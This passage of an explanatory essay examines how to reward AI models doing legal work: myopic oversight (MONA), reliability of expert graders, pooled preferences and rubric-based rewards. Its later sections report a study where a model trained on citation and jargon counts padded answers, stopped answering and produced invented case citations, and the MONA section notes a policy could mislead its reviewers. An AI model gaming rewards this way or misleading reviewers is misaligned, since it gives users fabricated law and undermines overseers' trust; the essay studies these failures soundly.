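Critics of this kind of supervision also expect it to reduce performance a lot. Suppose the lawyer asks the witness what time they left work. The question looks pointless to a reviewer who hasn't noticed that a toll record places the witness across town at the time of the crash. If the policy learns only from that reviewer's approval, it will stop asking such questions. A reviewer who read the whole file would see why the lawyer asked, but reviewing one question could then take almost as long as preparing the case.

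Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and that reviews during training can be much more thorough than is practical in live use. The policy can also explain its reason for asking the question, although they acknowledge that this gives it more opportunity to mislead the reviewer. They accept that the approach may have a drawback but do not measure it on a realistic task. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time.

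The MONA paper's example of what the method might lose is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. A surprising courtroom tactic could win because it is brilliant or because it exploits a weakness in the jury, and the verdict would be the same either way.

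## Expert ratings and written rubrics

An expert who reads the transcript of a trial may be able to tell a brilliant tactic from one that only exploited the jury. An expert can also rate a brief as soon as the lawyer finishes it, and rate it highly even if the case is hopeless. But the rating depends on the expert, much as a verdict depends on the judge.

### Justice Blackmun's grades

Ratings and results rarely exist for the same work. One exception is the US Supreme Court, where Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who argued before him. According to Above the Law, he used letter grades from 1970 to 1974, then a 100-point scale, and from 1978 to 1994 a scale from 0 to 8. In 1973 he gave future justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a C-plus and noted "Very precise. Female. Reads." The Court ruled 8–1 for the side she supported, with Blackmun in the majority.

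In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) compared the grades with the justices' votes and found a strong correlation, which remained after they controlled for ideology.

In *more on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Lax doubts that this shows arguments changing votes. A strong case is easier to argue well, so a high grade may only reflect the strength of the case. Suppose half of lawyers have strong cases ($m=1$), half have weak ones ($m=-1$), and oral argument has no effect. If 70% of the lawyers with strong cases get an A, but only 30% of those with weak cases do, lawyers with an A will win 59% of the time and the others 41%.

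Johnson and colleagues reply that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position. Lax agrees that the cases are difficult but points out that few will be perfectly balanced. He also thinks the control for ideology is weak, because it tracks changes in Blackmun's own voting rather than the views of individual lawyers. The study did not control for the quality of the written briefs, and a lawyer who argues well may also have filed a better brief.

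The grades are also a flawed measure of quality because Blackmun voted on the cases himself. He probably gave higher grades to arguments that persuaded him, so the grades partly reflect his decisions. Leaving out his vote would remove this direct link, but the other justices heard the same arguments, and some shared his views. A policy trained on such grades would learn to please Blackmun as well as to argue well. An independent rating has to come from someone who neither decides the case nor knows the result.

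### How far lawyers agree

If ratings are to replace results, different experts should give the same work similar scores. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews studies of legal grading. In one 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, so 58% of the variation in grades came from the professors' shared view of how the essays differed. The rest came from their individual tastes and from chance.

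Averaging several graders' scores helps. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ graders has reliability

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For 17 professors, this gives 0.96, which is what the study found. In *BenGER* (2026), three reviewers graded answers to German legal problems without seeing one another's scores. One reviewer had a reliability of 0.63 and the three together had 0.84, again as the formula predicts. Single grades still varied a lot in a German mock exam that Nagl describes, where 15 or 16 people graded each answer from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average.

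Even so, one rating can contain far more information than one court result. In Travis County, differences between lawyers explain only about 0.2% of the variation in whether a charge ends in dismissal. A lawyer's dismissal rate would have to cover about 600 charges to be as reliable as one professor's grades. This comparison favours ratings somewhat, because student essays probably differ more in quality than the work of practising lawyers does.

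In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks, such as answering the arguments in a brief, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the results. When a lawyer compared work from two levels, their choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true agreement may be higher, because the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the work.

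Agreement between experts also depends on what they are judging. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), splitting answers into separate points raised agreement between legal experts by 11% when they judged correctness. It made little difference when they judged relevance, and agreement there stayed low.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the graders are right. Nagl cites studies in which law graders gave higher marks to answers that were longer, had legible handwriting or used legal jargon. Averaging marks from more graders would not remove a preference they all share.

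### Strict raters and raters with different tastes

A policy can learn to persuade raters, just as it can learn to persuade judges, but a developer has much more control over raters. The developer can easily hide the lawyers' names from raters or give the same brief to ten of them, and no court would allow either.

Having raters score some of the same work makes it possible to correct for strictness. A simple model treats the score that rater $i$ gives to brief $j$ as

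$$y_{ij}=q_j-c_i+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $q_j$ is the brief's quality, $c_i$ the rater's severity and $\epsilon_{ij}$ chance. Suppose a strict rater gives brief A a 6 and brief B a 4, while a lenient rater gives B a 7 and brief C an 8. The lenient rater gave B three points more, so would probably have given A a 9. A is therefore better than C, although its raw score is lower. Without a brief that both raters scored, nobody could tell whether C was better or just had an easier rater.

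Asking each rater which of two briefs is better avoids this problem, because the rater's severity affects both equally. Comparing drafts within a group, as GRPO does, also cancels the rater's severity.

Neither method helps if raters value different qualities. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, represent this by giving each judge a "lens", a list of numbers $u_i$ for how much the judge cares about each quality. Each candidate has a matching list $v_j$ for how much of each quality it shows. Leaving out ties, which the full model also allows, the chance that judge $i$ prefers $j$ to $k$ is

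$$P(j\succ_i k)=\sigma\big(u_i\cdot(v_j-v_k)\big).$$

Suppose a cautious brief scores 2 for caution and 0 for force, and a forceful brief scores 0 for caution and 2 for force. A rater who gives caution a weight of 1 and force a weight of 0.5 values the cautious brief at 2 and the forceful one at 1, and prefers the cautious one 73% of the time. A rater with these weights swapped prefers it only 27% of the time. Both raters are equally strict, so correcting for severity won't make them agree.

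Chang and colleagues' method estimates the qualities and weights from the judges' choices, without anyone specifying them beforehand. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged one another's answers for kindness. They all used the same written criteria, but their ways of judging ranged from secular to sacred, with Richard Feynman and Lenin near one end and Pope Francis at the other. Legal experts could also apply the same rubric in different ways.

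### What pooling raters measures

Developers usually train one reward model on all raters' comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) examines what such a model learns when there is hidden context, which is anything missing from the data that affects raters' choices, such as their aims or knowledge. The paper proves that standard preference learning then ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats each of the others. This ranking can differ from one based on the options' average value to the raters.

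Suppose brief A is better written than brief B but gives the wrong filing deadline. All raters value B at 5. The 60% who miss the mistake value A at 6, and the 40% who notice it value A at 0, so A's average value is 3.6. But the training data record only that A won 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher. More comparisons by the same mix of raters would not change this.

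Raters can also exploit the method, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns. Suppose 60% of raters rank three briefs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C:

| | A's average chance of beating another brief | B's average chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 80% | 70% |
| B's supporters pretend that A is the worst | 60% | 70% |

B's supporters move B into first place by misreporting how A compares with C, a brief nobody wants. B would also come first if they honestly thought A was the worst, even though most raters would still think A was the best.

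A model chosen to imitate the raters can hide their disagreement, which matters in law because a minority view can turn out to be right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the official rules were clear about how to grade an answer, all 29 gave similar scores. Nagl reports that where the rules did not cover this, 22 of the models scored at or near the examiners' majority view and none reproduced the minority view, although it was defensible.

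### Does a rubric help?

A rubric makes raters look for the same things, which usually increases agreement. In a German study that Nagl cites, a scoring scheme cut the gap between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who checked each legal issue separately reached an agreement score of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

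The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did worse when scoring answers with rubrics than when comparing them in pairs. Each lawyer used an expert-written rubric on some tasks and compared pairs of answers on others. When comparing pairs, they chose the answer meant to be better 67% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took 4.7.

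Pooling judgments makes this difference much larger. Each pair of quality levels in a task received about 17 judgments. A majority of 17 independent judgments will be right about 93% of the time if each is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54% of the time. After pooling, the correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the comparisons and 0.15 for the rubrics.

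These results do not show that rubrics are generally worse. The "excellent" answers were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better work. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more issues, but the lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. Work from different levels got the same score on about three-quarters of individual criteria, so the rubrics may not have covered the qualities that the instructions varied.

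Rubrics let readers see why an answer got its score, and they help models grade. In *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), a model's grades for law exams correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93 when the model used a detailed rubric. But a model can still miss an error that should decide the grade. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

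### Training on legal rubrics

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, turned rubrics into rewards for Chinese legal writing. They divided quality into three dimensions:

- Style is how closely the wording matches real court judgments, including the use of legal terms and sentence length.
- Element is whether the answer correctly covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
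- Chain is whether the steps of reasoning are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition.

Five language models answered each question, and programs or another language model scored the answers using the rubrics. Cai and colleagues then trained a reward model for each dimension to predict which of two answers had the higher score. They used these reward models to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters by GRPO, separately for each dimension:

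| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Imitation, then a simple automatic reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Imitation, then the rubric-trained reward model | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

In the Element and Chain columns, the simple reward was for a correct final answer, and in the Style column it was for matching the wording of a reference text.

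The Element result is the strongest, because the test compared the model's answers with known charges, sentences and sums of money. A policy that had only learned to score well with the reward model would not have improved on this test. Accuracy on financial calculations was 81.8% after imitation, 89.8% with the reward model and 75.8% with the outcome reward.

Cai and colleagues think the rubrics helped because they supervise the reasoning that leads to an answer. The table gives little support for this. The reasoning score rose by only 0.4 points over imitation, a gain that another training run might reverse. The large gain came from the reward for covering the right content. The questions also had known answers and no opposing lawyer, so they don't show whether the method would produce better advocates.

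The Style reward penalises any departure from typical court writing. Sentences in the sample of real judgments averaged 65 Chinese characters, so an answer in short, clear sentences would lose points. The problem is limited as long as other rewards measure content and reasoning.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained the same size of Qwen3 model on appearance alone. Their reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions:

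| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, counting missing answers as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The model answered only about 35 questions after training, so the last row doesn't show that it got better at law. On a smaller test set, it answered five and got one right.

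The length limit may explain most of the missing answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to put its answer at the end. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so the model wrote as much as it could and often reached the limit before answering. If the model can write equally long, citation-filled text with or without an answer, it earns the same reward either way. In that case, never answering is not the best strategy under such a reward, as Sahoo and Shenk claim it is, but only as good as answering. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering.

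This reward was intentionally bad, and few developers would use one that ignores the answer, but it shows how much damage a missing criterion can do. Finding the invented cases requires looking up each one, not just quickly checking the citations, because every case name extracted from the trained model's answers in one test set had a plausible format.

### Rubric rewards outside law

Rubric rewards have also worked in other fields. Yang and colleagues cite Viswanathan and co-authors (2025), who found that models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. They also cite Gunjal and co-authors (2026), whose rubric rewards for medicine and science beat rewards based on a judge's single overall score.

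In the comparisons Nagl reviews, model-generated rubrics fell short of expert ones, although much of this research assumes that a model can write a rubric from a reference answer about as well as an expert can. A model that could do so would save experts a lot of work. Nagl reports that each question in one Chinese legal benchmark took about three hours of expert time. Law may be a harder case than medicine or science, because legal experts often disagree about what the reference answer should be.

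A policy can also overfit to the model that applies the rubric. Nagl and co-authors found in earlier work that instructions tuned to satisfy a strict AI grader became too specialised to that grader, while those tuned to a lenient one transferred better to others. Developers should therefore test a trained policy with a grader that was not used in training, just as they should test a negotiator against a held-out opponent.

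### Testing rubrics against results

Expert opinion can be a poor guide to winning. Campaign professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages would persuade voters, and published rankings of law firms barely correlated with success in court. A developer who wants to win might therefore test a rubric against results and keep only the criteria that predict wins.

Ordinary court records cannot reliably show whether a rating method measures quality. As with Blackmun's grades, a strong case makes it easier to write a brief that scores well. Yang and colleagues warn that a method could track results only because it picks up such confounders, or could measure quality accurately and still predict results badly.

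A fair test would randomise the briefs. For each case, a lawyer would prepare two acceptable drafts, raters would score both without knowing the result, and a coin toss would decide which one to file. The lotteries described earlier assigned lawyers or judges, so they can't supply this comparison.

Suppose that in evenly balanced cases, a brief whose quality is one standard deviation higher wins two percentage points more often. By the rule used earlier for comparing two policies, detecting this would take about

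$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times0.5}{0.02}\right)^2=4{,}900$$

cases if the rubric measured quality perfectly. Nagl gives the reliability of the rubric scores in Yang and colleagues' study as 0.44. With one rater that reliable, the test would need about $4{,}900/0.44$, or 11,000 cases. Having several raters score each brief would reduce the number, but testing every criterion separately would increase it. If the effect were five points instead of two, fewer than 2,000 cases would be enough even with one rater.

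Lawyers also could not ethically file a draft they thought was clearly worse, so the two drafts in each case would have to be close in quality or differ in ways that lawyers disagree about. Detecting small differences takes more cases. A developer could use simulated judges instead, but the test would show only what appeals to those simulated judges.

Even a perfect test of this kind would show only which criteria help a brief win, and these may differ from the criteria that make it sound. The rubric should include a check that every cited case exists, even if that check had no effect on verdicts.

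Planted errors can test whether raters recognise sound work, without using wins or losses. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance, with one flaw in one conversation of each pair. An AI judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation and identified the flaw's type and location. A legal version could add an invented citation to a brief or remove its answer to the other side's best argument. This would show which raters catch known mistakes, but not which can recognise a good strategy.
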